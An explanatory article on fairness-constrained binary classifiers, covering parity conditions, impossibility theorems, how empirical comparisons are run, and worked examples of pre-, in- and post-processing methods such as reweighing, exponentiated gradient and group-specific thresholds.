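# Empirical comparisons of fairness-constrained classifiers

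## What are fairness-constrained classifiers, and how are they scored?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. In the fairness literature, it usually sorts people into two classes. Lenders use classifiers to pick out applicants who will probably repay, and some US courts use them to mark defendants as likely to reoffend. In a fairness-constrained classifier, some statistic of the decisions, such as the share of applicants approved, must also be equal or nearly equal across groups such as men and women. Developers train an unconstrained model for accuracy alone.

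There are many methods for building such classifiers. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 341 studies of bias mitigation. Some methods alter the training data (pre-processing), some the training procedure (in-processing) and some the outputs of a finished model (post-processing). Comparison studies run many of them on the same data and measure how often each resulting model's decisions are right and how far they fall from parity.

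### From a score to a decision

In binary classification, each person has features (known facts such as income, age and past defaults) and a label, the outcome to predict, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A learning algorithm fits a model to past cases whose labels are known. The model then uses a new person's features to compute a risk score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of a positive label. The classifier combines this model with a decision threshold, accepting everyone who scores above the threshold and rejecting everyone else.

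The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both are equally bad and the score matches the true probability, a threshold of one half makes the fewest errors, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. The chapter also gives the example of a lender who loses six times as much on a default as a repaid loan brings in. The best threshold for that lender is 6/7, or about 0.86.

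The sensitive attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. Deleting it from the features achieves little, because a model can in effect reconstruct it from the remaining ones. For example, a visit to Pinterest is a weak clue to a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together allow an accurate guess.

Take two groups of 1,000 people each, and one classifier that decides on all of them.

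| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Positives accepted | 400 | 140 |
| Positives rejected | 100 | 60 |
| Negatives accepted | 100 | 80 |
| Negatives rejected | 400 | 720 |

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the true label. The classifier makes 400 correct acceptances and 400 correct rejections in group A, and 140 and 720 in group B, so its accuracy is 1,660 out of 2,000, or 0.83. The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier accepts. It is 500 of 1,000 in group A, or 0.50, and 220 of 1,000 in group B, or 0.22.

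The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier accepts, which is 400/500 = 0.8 in group A and 140/200 = 0.7 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom it accepts, which is 100/500 = 0.2 in group A and 80/800 = 0.1 in group B. Accuracy is higher in group B (0.86) than in group A (0.80) because most of group B is negative and a strict classifier gets most negatives right. Judged by accuracy alone, group B seems better served, although its qualified members are less likely to be accepted than group A's.

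Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the classifier accepts more positive and negative cases. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier accepts nobody to the corner where it accepts everybody, and a score no better than guessing gives a straight diagonal between them. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Each group has its own curve, and the classifier in the table is at (0.2, 0.8) on group A's curve and (0.1, 0.7) on group B's.

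"Positive" means only that the label is 1. In lending, a positive label usually favors the applicant, so the harmful error is a false negative. When the task is predicting reoffending, a positive label counts against the person, and a false positive can lead to their detention.

### The parity conditions

Write Ŷ for the classifier's decision, Y for the true label and G for the group. Demographic parity holds when the selection rates are equal:

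P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is meant to protect each group's share of whatever is being allocated, on the view that all groups have an equal claim to it. The formula doesn't use the true label, so errors in the recorded labels cannot distort the test. In the example, the violation is 0.50 − 0.22 = 0.28.

The disparate impact ratio makes the same comparison by division:

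P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

In the example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.22/0.50 = 0.44, where 1 would mean parity. A minimum ratio protects the less favoured group when selection is rare, because rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5. Some authors link a minimum of 0.8 to the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of disparate impact law, and 0.44 is far below that.

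Equal opportunity compares only the people whose true label is positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that people who merit the positive decision have the same chance of receiving it in either group, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. It places no condition on how the classifier treats everyone else. If the classifier approves 80% of the borrowers who would repay in one group and 70% in the other, the violation is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

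Equalized odds adds the same equality for the truly negative:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

It protects people from bearing more than their share of the classifier's mistakes, whether wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances. It also gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on the group the model predicts worst, because the model's performance on that group limits its performance on every group.

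In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity. They objected that an employer can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each, and that the condition rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. In the example, a classifier that made no mistakes would accept 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, for a disparate impact ratio of 0.4, slightly worse than the flawed classifier's.

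Equalized odds also has critics. It treats the recorded label as the measure of who deserves what, which is a problem if the label reflects an old injustice. And when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor generally has unequal error rates, so equalizing them can make predictions for some group worse than they need to be. Even so, Benítez-Peña and colleagues, writing ten years later, still count demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity among the most widely used group conditions.

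Trained models seldom reach parity exactly, so studies allow some slack. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, score the violation of equalized odds as the largest gap between any two groups in either the true or false positive rate, which is the smallest slack under which the condition holds. In the example, this is 0.1. Other studies average the two gaps, as *FairBalance* (2021) does with its "average odds difference". The average is also 0.1 here, but only because the two gaps are equal. If the false positive gap shrank to 0.02, the largest gap would still be 0.1 and the average would be 0.06. The formula that Benítez-Peña and colleagues print takes no absolute values, so a true positive rate 0.1 too low and a false positive rate 0.1 too high would cancel to zero.

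*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest departure from 1. The overall selection rate in the example is 0.36, so a demographic parity violation of 0.28 becomes 0.39 with this formula. Violations from different studies can be compared directly only if they were calculated with the same formula.

### Why the conditions conflict

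It would be convenient to demand all of these at once. With unequal base rates that is impossible for any classifier worth using, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let p be a group's base rate. Its selection rate is then

p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

Suppose a method achieves equalized odds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups. The selection rates in the example then differ by (0.5 − 0.2)(t − f). This difference is zero only if t = f, meaning the classifier accepts unqualified and qualified people at the same rate. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.32.

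Moving towards demographic parity can widen the gap in true positive rates. Suppose the decision maker raises the threshold in group A and lowers it in group B, so that the classifier accepts 340 positives and 60 negatives in group A, and 165 positives and 135 negatives in group B. The selection rates become 0.40 and 0.30, which reduces the gap between them from 0.28 to 0.10. But the true positive rates become 0.68 and 0.825, so their gap grows from 0.1 to 0.145 and now favors group B instead of group A. Accuracy also falls to 0.805.

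The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity: among the people it rated high risk, the same share reoffended in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible, and that the second makes some imbalance of the kind ProPublica found unavoidable. The link is an identity that holds in any group:

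false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who are truly positive. In the example it is 400/500 = 0.80 for group A and 140/220 = 0.64 for group B, and the identity gives the false positive rates of 0.2 and 0.1. If PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group, the false positive rates must be 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B, whatever the learning algorithm, because the factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

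In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The identity relating base rates, predictive value and error rates does not alone determine how large the imbalance is or how much of it falls on each type of error.

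Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores before thresholding. Scores are calibrated within groups if, for example, about 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 are truly positive. They are balanced if the truly positive have the same average score in both groups, and so do the truly negative. Scores can be both calibrated and balanced only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

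In the example, a calibrated score averages 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, because those are the base rates. If positives have the same average score x in both groups, and negatives have the same average score y, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the score must predict every outcome perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

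These incompatibility results are theorems, so experiments cannot overturn them, and recent work such as Wilms and Heitz (2026), *Fairness vs Performance*, takes them as given. They affect empirical comparisons because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated in each group. An unconstrained model will therefore usually violate equalized odds when base rates differ, so each study has to specify which condition its classifiers should meet.

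### How a comparison runs

A comparison starts with datasets in which the true labels are recorded. Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, used five. The smallest contained 118 firefighters' results on a disputed promotion exam. The largest, Adult Income, covered 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Each pairing of a dataset with a sensitive attribute is a scenario, so Adult with race and Adult with sex count as two.

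Many earlier researchers had tested their own method on data they had prepared their own way, so it was hard to tell whether a good result came from the method or the preparation. Friedler and colleagues gave every method the same prepared data and the same ten random splits. In each split, they trained the models on two thirds of the dataset and scored them only on the remaining third, since a model can score far better on data it has already seen.

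Cruz and Hardt split each dataset into 60% for training the models, 20% for choosing among them and setting thresholds (the validation set), and 20% for measuring the results. They used four base models, the ordinary learning algorithms to which a fairness method is applied: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They combined these with five fairness methods wherever the software allowed and added the four unconstrained versions, for a total of 20 pairings. Most algorithms have settings that a developer fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a forest, and these can change both accuracy and parity substantially. Cruz and Hardt drew 50 random combinations of settings for each pairing, which produced 1,000 models per dataset and 11,000 in total.

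Two fairness-constrained classifiers may be designed for different tasks. Defrance and colleagues list four ways in which methods can differ: the stage at which they intervene, how they encode groups, the parity condition they target, and whether they adjust final decisions or the scores behind them. The encoding of groups is easy to overlook. A method that encodes race only as "white" and "non-white" can hide a large gap for one minority behind a small gap for another, and one that handles race and sex separately may miss a gap that affects Black women in particular. Finer groups reveal more, but they contain fewer people, so the estimates are less reliable. The parity condition also matters, because a method designed for demographic parity is at a disadvantage when methods are compared on equalized odds.

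### How to read accuracy against violation

Results are usually shown as a scatter plot in which each dot is one trained model. The horizontal axis shows the violation of some parity condition and the vertical axis shows accuracy, both on test data, so the best position is the top left corner. (Some papers plot a fairness score instead, which moves the best position to the top right.) With demographic parity on the horizontal axis, the original classifier from the example has a violation of 0.28 and an accuracy of 0.83. The version with separate thresholds has a violation of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.805. A classifier that rejects everybody has a violation of 0 and an accuracy of 0.65, because it is right about the 1,300 of the 2,000 people who are truly negative.

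One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and violation and strictly better on one of them. None of these three dominates another, so together they form a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. The version with separate thresholds would dominate a fourth model with a violation of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.79. Ranking two models on the frontier requires deciding how much accuracy a given reduction in violation is worth. A fairer way to compare methods is to pick one level of violation, say 0.10, and see which method is most accurate at that level.

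Which classifiers are on the frontier depends on the fairness condition plotted. When the horizontal axis shows equalized odds, the original classifier has a violation of 0.10 and the version with separate thresholds has a violation of 0.145. The original is then better on both axes, so the version with separate thresholds, which had looked like a reasonable compromise, is no longer on the frontier.

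The classifier that rejects everybody provides a baseline for judging fairness methods. Suppose the decision maker flips a coin for each person, using the original classifier on heads and rejecting on tails. The expected accuracy is 0.74, halfway between the original classifier's 0.83 and the 0.65 from rejecting everybody, and the demographic parity gap halves to 0.14. Changing the odds of the coin traces a straight line between the two classifiers' dots, and a fairness method that lands below the line is less accurate than random rejection at the same gap. According to Defrance and colleagues, an earlier benchmark called Fairea uses a similar idea, randomly flipping a model's decisions to mark the worst trade-off a method should ever show.

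Researchers usually trace a method's frontier by varying one setting. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) varies the weight on a fairness penalty during training, using values of 0.1, 0.7, 10 and 25. The larger weights give models that are closer to parity but less accurate. The two most accurate models in that comparison, the general-purpose TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, are at the least fair end of the frontier.

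A plotted frontier covers only the models that somebody trained, so better models may exist. Wilms and Heitz worked out the best frontier that any decision rule could achieve. They found that the best rules apply a separate threshold in each group to a person's probability of a positive label. The best achievable frontier depends on the population, the decision maker's gains and losses, and the fairness score. For some fairness scores, the best rule selects people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones, which few would call fair to those individuals.

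Some studies reduce the curve to one number. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses hypervolume, which is the area between the frontier and a reference point chosen to represent poor accuracy and a large violation. The number depends on the reference point, although moving the point left that study's ranking of methods largely unchanged. Two methods can also have the same area when one is more accurate at small violations and the other at large ones, so a user who needs a gap below 0.05 still has to check that part of the curve.

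## How do the compared methods work?

About a dozen procedures recur across the comparisons, and all of them need the sensitive attribute. Some need it only for the training data. Others also need it for every new person, so a lender who doesn't record applicants' race can't use them. Using the attribute in decisions can also create legal problems. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted classifiers that leave it out of decisions, because a decision maker who uses it to offset past discrimination may be held responsible for discriminating in the opposite direction.

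### Pre-processing

Reweighing changes how much each training example counts. If group and label had nothing to do with each other, the share of people with group g and label y would be P(G = g) × P(Y = y). Kamiran and Calders weight each example by the ratio of this expected share to the actual one, and the software library Holistic AI uses the same formula:

weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

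The 2,000 people from the earlier example can serve as training data. Half of them are in group A, 35% are positive, and 25% are both, so a positive member of A gets the weight 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.70.

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, negative | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, positive | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, negative | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

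After weighting, both groups have a base rate of 0.35. The base model then trains as usual, except that a mistake on a positive member of B adds 2.5 times as much to the training loss as a mistake on a positive member of A. The resulting classifier can decide on new people without knowing their group, but its selection rates may still differ between groups. If income predicts the label and people in A earn more, it will still accept more people from A.

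Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For those, Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling, which duplicates or drops people until the four cells really do contain 350, 650, 350 and 650 examples. They also tried changing the labels themselves, a method they called massaging and others call relabelling. The number of labels to change in each group is

M = (gap in base rates) × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total size)

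which is 0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 150 in the example. A preliminary model scores everyone. The method then turns the 150 highest-scoring negatives in B into positives and the 150 lowest-scoring positives in A into negatives, so that both groups have 350 positives. These are the cases nearest the decision boundary, where a changed label should do the least damage to accuracy. Kamiran and Calders altered only the training data and always tested on the original labels.

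Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, edited the features and left the labels unchanged. They relied on a theorem that a dataset allows a classifier with a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 or less exactly when people's group can be guessed from their features with a low enough balanced error rate. This is the average of the error rates in the two groups, and it is 0.5 for blind guessing. If the classifier accepts a share β of the disadvantaged group, the critical value is 1/2 − β/8. For the earlier classifier, β is 0.22 and the critical value is 0.47. Guessing "A" for everyone it accepts and "B" for everyone it rejects is wrong for 50% of A and 22% of B, a balanced error rate of 0.36. This is below 0.47, as the theorem requires for a classifier with a ratio of 0.44.

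If the features contained no information about group membership, no classifier trained on them could have disparate impact. The disparate impact remover moves the data towards this condition by adjusting one numerical feature at a time. It finds a person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the value at the same rank in a "median" distribution that lies between those of the groups. This preserves the order within each group. In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, women's test scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and the median distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

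A full repair discards information, so a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far each value moves toward its fully repaired value. At λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. New applicants need the same repair as the training data, so the decision maker has to know their group. The method also needs features whose values have an order, and Feldman and colleagues dropped features without one. Because the method repairs each feature separately, differences in how features combine can still reveal the group.

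The correlation remover, which Cruz and Hardt tested, is a similar but cruder method. It fits a linear regression of each feature on the sensitive attribute and keeps only the part the regression doesn't explain. On the test scores, it would give men and women the same mean but leave the women's scores twice as spread out, so a high cut-off would still select more women. It too requires each new person's group.

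Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, went further and replaced the features altogether. Their method places a small number of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the people, and describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The closer the prototype, the higher the probability. Training adjusts the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

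L = a_z L_z + a_x L_x + a_y L_y

L_z is the sum, over all prototypes, of the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of belonging to each prototype. L_x is the squared error when the method reconstructs a person's original features from the prototypes. L_y is the usual training loss for predicting the label. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by the person's probabilities of belonging to each prototype. The developer chooses the weights a_z, a_x and a_y.

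Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial party to produce the new representation and a vendor to build classifiers from that representation alone. If L_z is zero, the groups' average predictions must be equal, because each prediction is a linear function of the person's prototype probabilities. But equal averages don't guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.45, while half of group B score 0.8 and the other half 0.1. Both averages are 0.45, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts nobody in A and half of B. In the extended version of the method, the distance to a prototype depends on the person's group, so it needs the sensitive attribute for new people as well.

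### In-processing with penalties and adversaries

The simplest way to build parity into training is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on parity, which the developer chooses. Penalty methods measure the parity violation using the model's scores instead of its decisions, because decisions jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so gradient descent, which improves a model through many tiny changes, could not reduce a violation measured from decisions.

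*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) compared several such penalties on neural networks. Gap regularisation penalises the absolute difference between the groups' average scores. For equal opportunity, it averages only over people whose true label is positive, and for equalized odds, it adds the gap among people whose true label is negative. Because it compares only averages, the penalty can be zero when selection rates differ, as in the example with the 0.45 scores, where the rates are 0 and 0.5.

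The prejudice remover penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

Σ P(ŷ, g) × ln [ P(ŷ, g) / (P(ŷ) × P(g)) ]

The sum has one term for each combination of prediction and group. It is 0.043 for the earlier classifier's decisions. It would be zero under demographic parity and 0.69 if the classifier accepted everyone in A and nobody in B. During training, the method computes the sum from predicted probabilities so that gradient descent can reduce it.

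The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares people in pairs, using one function to measure how similar their scores are and another to measure how similar their sensitive attributes are. It centres both sets of similarities around their averages, multiplies them pair by pair and takes the mean. The result is large if people in the same group tend to have similar scores. With a suitable similarity function, such as the common Gaussian one, the result is zero only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in every group, so HSIC would detect the mismatch that gap regularisation misses.

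None of these methods needs the sensitive attribute after training. Their λ values are on different scales, so comparing them at equal λ would be meaningless. Han and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 4 for gap regularisation and from 50 to 1,000 for HSIC.

A constraint can take the place of a penalty. In 2017 Zafar and colleagues proposed training a classifier for accuracy while capping the covariance between the sensitive attribute and the person's signed distance from the decision boundary:

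| (1/n) Σ (g_i − ḡ) × d(x_i) | ≤ c

Here g_i is 1 for a member of group A and 0 for a member of group B, ḡ is the average of g_i, and d(x_i) is positive on the accepting side of the boundary and negative on the other. For a linear model such as logistic regression, the distance is a linear function of the parameters, so standard solvers can find the best model that meets the cap. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the gap between the groups' average distances. The constraint therefore controls the gap between averages, as gap regularisation does, and selection rates can still differ when the averages are equal.

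Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula with a second model. This model, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the classifier's output. The classifier trains to predict the label well and, at the same time, to make the adversary's predictions bad:

minimise over the classifier, maximise over the adversary: (classifier's loss) − λ × (adversary's loss)

If even a well-trained adversary does no better than guessing, the output carries no usable information about the group, which amounts to demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so it can succeed only if the output reveals something about the group beyond what the label reveals. Han and colleagues trained the classifier and adversary with gradient reversal. In ordinary training, the adversary's error signal would flow back into the classifier and make the adversary's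 task easier. Gradient reversal flips the signal's sign where it enters the classifier, so a single training pass improves the adversary and makes the classifier's output less informative about the group. Because each model keeps changing in response to the other, training may never settle.

LAFTR, from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), trains an adversary to predict a person's group from an intermediate representation of that person instead of from the final score. It borrows this set-up from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to tell it from real data. Training also penalises errors in predicting the label and in reconstructing the original features. As with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, other developers can build their own classifiers on the representation.

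### The exponentiated gradient reduction

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, objected that methods which constrain a stand-in, such as a correlation, guarantee parity only under strong assumptions about the data and work only for particular families of models. Their method constrains the decisions themselves. It treats the base model as a black box and needs only an algorithm that can train on weighted examples. For demographic parity the problem is

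minimise err(Q) subject to | selection rate of g − overall selection rate | ≤ ε, for every group g

where Q is the classifier, err(Q) is its share of wrong decisions and ε is the slack. The condition compares each group with the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to 2ε, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on bias mitigation methods, points out. A developer who wants a gap of at most 0.10 should set ε to 0.05.

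Each condition splits into two inequalities, one against selecting the group too often and one against selecting it too rarely, so two groups give four constraints. The quantity v_k(Q) is how far the classifier Q strays in the direction that constraint k forbids. The earlier classifier selects 0.50 of A, 0.22 of B and 0.36 overall, so v is +0.14 for "A too often" and "B too rarely", and −0.14 for the other two constraints.

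The method then folds the constraints into the objective with a Lagrangian, a standard device in constrained optimisation:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k × (v_k(Q) − ε)

Each multiplier λ_k is the penalty per unit of violation of constraint k. The multipliers cannot be negative, and their sum can be at most B, which the developer sets. Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the classifier to minimize L and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. If the classifier violates any constraints, the second player's best reply is to set the multiplier for the most violated one to B and the rest to zero. If it violates none, the best reply is to set them all to zero. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and the classifier is the most accurate one that meets the constraints, apart from a small error due to the cap B.

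The algorithm approaches the equilibrium by repeated play. It keeps a running total θ_k for each constraint, starting at zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Set the prices to λ_k = B × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).
2. Train the classifier that minimises L at these prices.
3. Measure its violations and add η × (v_k − ε) to each θ_k, where η is a learning rate.

The exponential in step 1 gives the method its name and makes the penalty for violating a constraint rise quickly if the classifiers keep violating it. After each round, the algorithm averages the classifiers and penalties so far and calculates how much either player could still gain by deviating from these averages. It stops when this gain falls below a tolerance ν.

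Step 2 looks hard but turns out to be ordinary training with altered weights. At fixed prices, L is a sum of costs over individual people. Let λ_g be the "too often" price minus the "too rarely" price for group g, and let p_g be the group's share of the data. Rejecting a person costs 1 if they are truly positive and 0 otherwise. Accepting them costs

(1 if truly negative, otherwise 0) + λ_g / p_g − Σ λ_a

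where the sum runs over all groups. For each person, the algorithm takes the cheaper decision as the training label and the difference between the two costs as the weight.

In the example, with B = 10, η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, all multipliers are equal in the first round. The "too often" and "too rarely" multipliers cancel, and the algorithm trains the unconstrained model. That model's violations move θ to 0.026 for the two broken constraints and −0.030 for the others. The net multiplier λ_A becomes 0.11 and λ_B becomes −0.11. Since each group is half of the data, the penalty for accepting anyone from A rises by 0.22 and the penalty for accepting anyone from B falls by 0.22. In the second round, positive members of A and negative members of B get the weight 0.78, while negative members of A and positive members of B get 1.22. The pattern resembles reweighing, but these weights keep changing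 until the decisions meet the constraints. The method can also relabel people. If the added penalty for A grew to 1.2, accepting a positive member of A would be penalised more than rejecting them, and the algorithm would train on that person as a negative with weight 0.2.

How the weights affect decisions depends on the features. Suppose the model estimates probabilities well and the features identify the group. Accepting a person from A with probability p of being positive then has an expected loss of 1 − p + 0.22, and rejecting them has an expected loss of p, so accepting has the lower loss only when p is above 0.61. For B the cut-off is 0.39, so the second round amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. If the features don't identify the group, the model has to rely on features that correlate with it. The method needs the sensitive attribute only in training, though Agarwal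 and colleagues included it among the features in their experiments so that all the compared methods had the same information.

The final product is a randomised classifier. For each new person, it picks one of the trained models at random and applies that model's decision. Mixing allows it to satisfy constraints that no single model in the collection satisfies. For example, if one model's selection rate is 0.28 higher for group A than for group B, and another's is 0.04 lower, using the first with probability 1/8 and the second with probability 7/8 gives an expected gap of zero. However, *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that a loan applicant could apply several times and get different answers. The method must also store every model it mixes, which *FIFA* (2022) considers less feasible for very large models. Training also takes longer. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, exponentiated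 gradient took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient boosting model underneath.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling error, the resulting classifier's error rate exceeds the best achievable by at most 2ν and its violation exceeds the slack by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 10, the excess violation could be about 0.1, so the guarantee is weak. Raising B to 100 cuts this bound to about 0.01 but multiplies the maximum number of rounds by 100, because that number grows with the square of B. Sampling error for a group typically shrinks with the square root of its number of training examples, so it is ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

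For users who want a single fixed model, Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search, which trains one model for each of a range of fairness penalties and keeps the one with the preferred balance of accuracy and parity. With two groups and demographic parity, the search varies only one number, because the penalty for one group determines the reward for the other. With four groups, it would have to vary three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues judged would take too much computation.

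For equalized odds, the surcharge depends on the true label as well as the group. Reweighing corresponds to one point on this grid. A surcharge of 0.30 for everyone in A, a discount of 0.75 for positive members of B and a discount of 0.19 for negative members of B reproduce its weights of 0.70, 1.30, 1.75 and 0.81. Reweighing therefore belongs to the same family, with weights fixed in advance. The family covers only fairness conditions that depend on an event not involving the classifier's decision. This includes equal opportunity but excludes predictive parity, which concerns only the people the classifier accepts.

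FairGBM, which Cruz and Hardt also tested, applies the Lagrangian idea inside gradient boosting. Gradient boosting builds a model by adding many small decision trees one after another. FairGBM adjusts the penalty weights on the fairness constraints after each tree instead of training a new model each time. It uses smooth approximations of the error rates so that it can compute a gradient for fitting the next tree. The result is a single model that always makes the same decision for the same input.

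### Post-processing

Post-processing uses a sample of people with known scores, groups and true labels to set the rule that turns scores into decisions. Applying the rule to a new person requires only their score and group. Because post-processing never needs the features, a developer can apply it to a model bought from somebody else. Kamiran and Calders had already described separate thresholds for two groups in 2011, but they set the idea aside because it uses the sensitive attribute in every decision.

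For demographic parity, the rule chooses a threshold for each group so that the selection rates match. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues choose a target true positive rate and find the threshold in each group that achieves it. Raising the target increases both true positives and false positives. The total loss has a single minimum as the target varies, so a simple search can find the best target. People in the same group with the same score get the same decision.

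Equalized odds is harder because every group has to be at the same point in the ROC plane, but a single threshold can only put a group on its own curve, and the curves may meet only at the corners. Hardt and colleagues solve this by choosing randomly between two thresholds, which lets a group reach any point on the straight line between the thresholds' points on its curve. Each group can then reach every point in the convex hull of its curve, the smallest region without dents that contains the whole curve. Equalized odds is possible wherever the hulls of all the groups overlap, and the best rule is the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss.

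The earlier classifier, with false and true positive rates of (0.2, 0.8) in group A and (0.1, 0.7) in group B, illustrates the geometry even without scores. A's hull has an edge from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.8), and B's has an edge from (0.1, 0.7) to (1, 1). These edges cross at (2/11, 8/11), or about (0.18, 0.73), the most accurate point that both groups can reach. The rule reaches it by randomly rejecting one in eleven of the people in A whom the classifier accepted and randomly accepting one in eleven of the people in B whom it rejected. The violation of equalized odds falls from 0.10 to zero, and accuracy falls from 0.83 to 0.79.

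Using scores can reduce the number of random decisions. Each group then has a lower and an upper threshold. The rule accepts everyone above the upper threshold, rejects everyone below the lower one and flips a weighted coin only for people in between, whose cases are less clear. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the same hulls but chooses each group's error rates directly instead of searching through thresholds.

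Hardt and colleagues' procedure aims for exact parity. To compare it with methods that don't, Cruz and Hardt worked out the best post-processing rule for any chosen slack r. Each group g has its own false positive rate f_g and true positive rate t_g, and these are the unknowns:

minimise C_FP × P(Y = 0) × f + C_FN × P(Y = 1) × (1 − t)

where f = Σ P(G = g | Y = 0) × f_g and t = Σ P(G = g | Y = 1) × t_g

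subject to

- (f_g, t_g) lies in the hull of group g, for every group
- |f_a − f_b| ≤ r and |t_a − t_b| ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b

C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative, and f and t are the rates for the whole population. On a finite sample, each hull is a polygon, and each of its edges gives one linear inequality. The objective and the other conditions are also linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The solution is one point for each group, which the rule achieves with a single threshold or a mixture of two thresholds. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds.

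In the example, with equal costs for both errors, a slack of 0.10 leaves the classifier unchanged, since its violation is already 0.10. A slack of 0.05 moves A to about (0.19, 0.76) and B to about (0.14, 0.71), for an accuracy of 0.81. The rule now changes one in 22 of the relevant decisions instead of one in eleven. Some randomness remains because the example has only one threshold per group. A full set of scores offers many thresholds, so each group can often use a single threshold of its own and stay within the slack. In Cruz and Hardt's illustration, a slack of 0.05 made random decisions unnecessary.

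Changing the slack only requires solving this small problem again with the same scores, whereas a penalty method must train a new model for each λ and exponentiated gradient must rerun the whole game for each ε.

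## Does any one method win across datasets?

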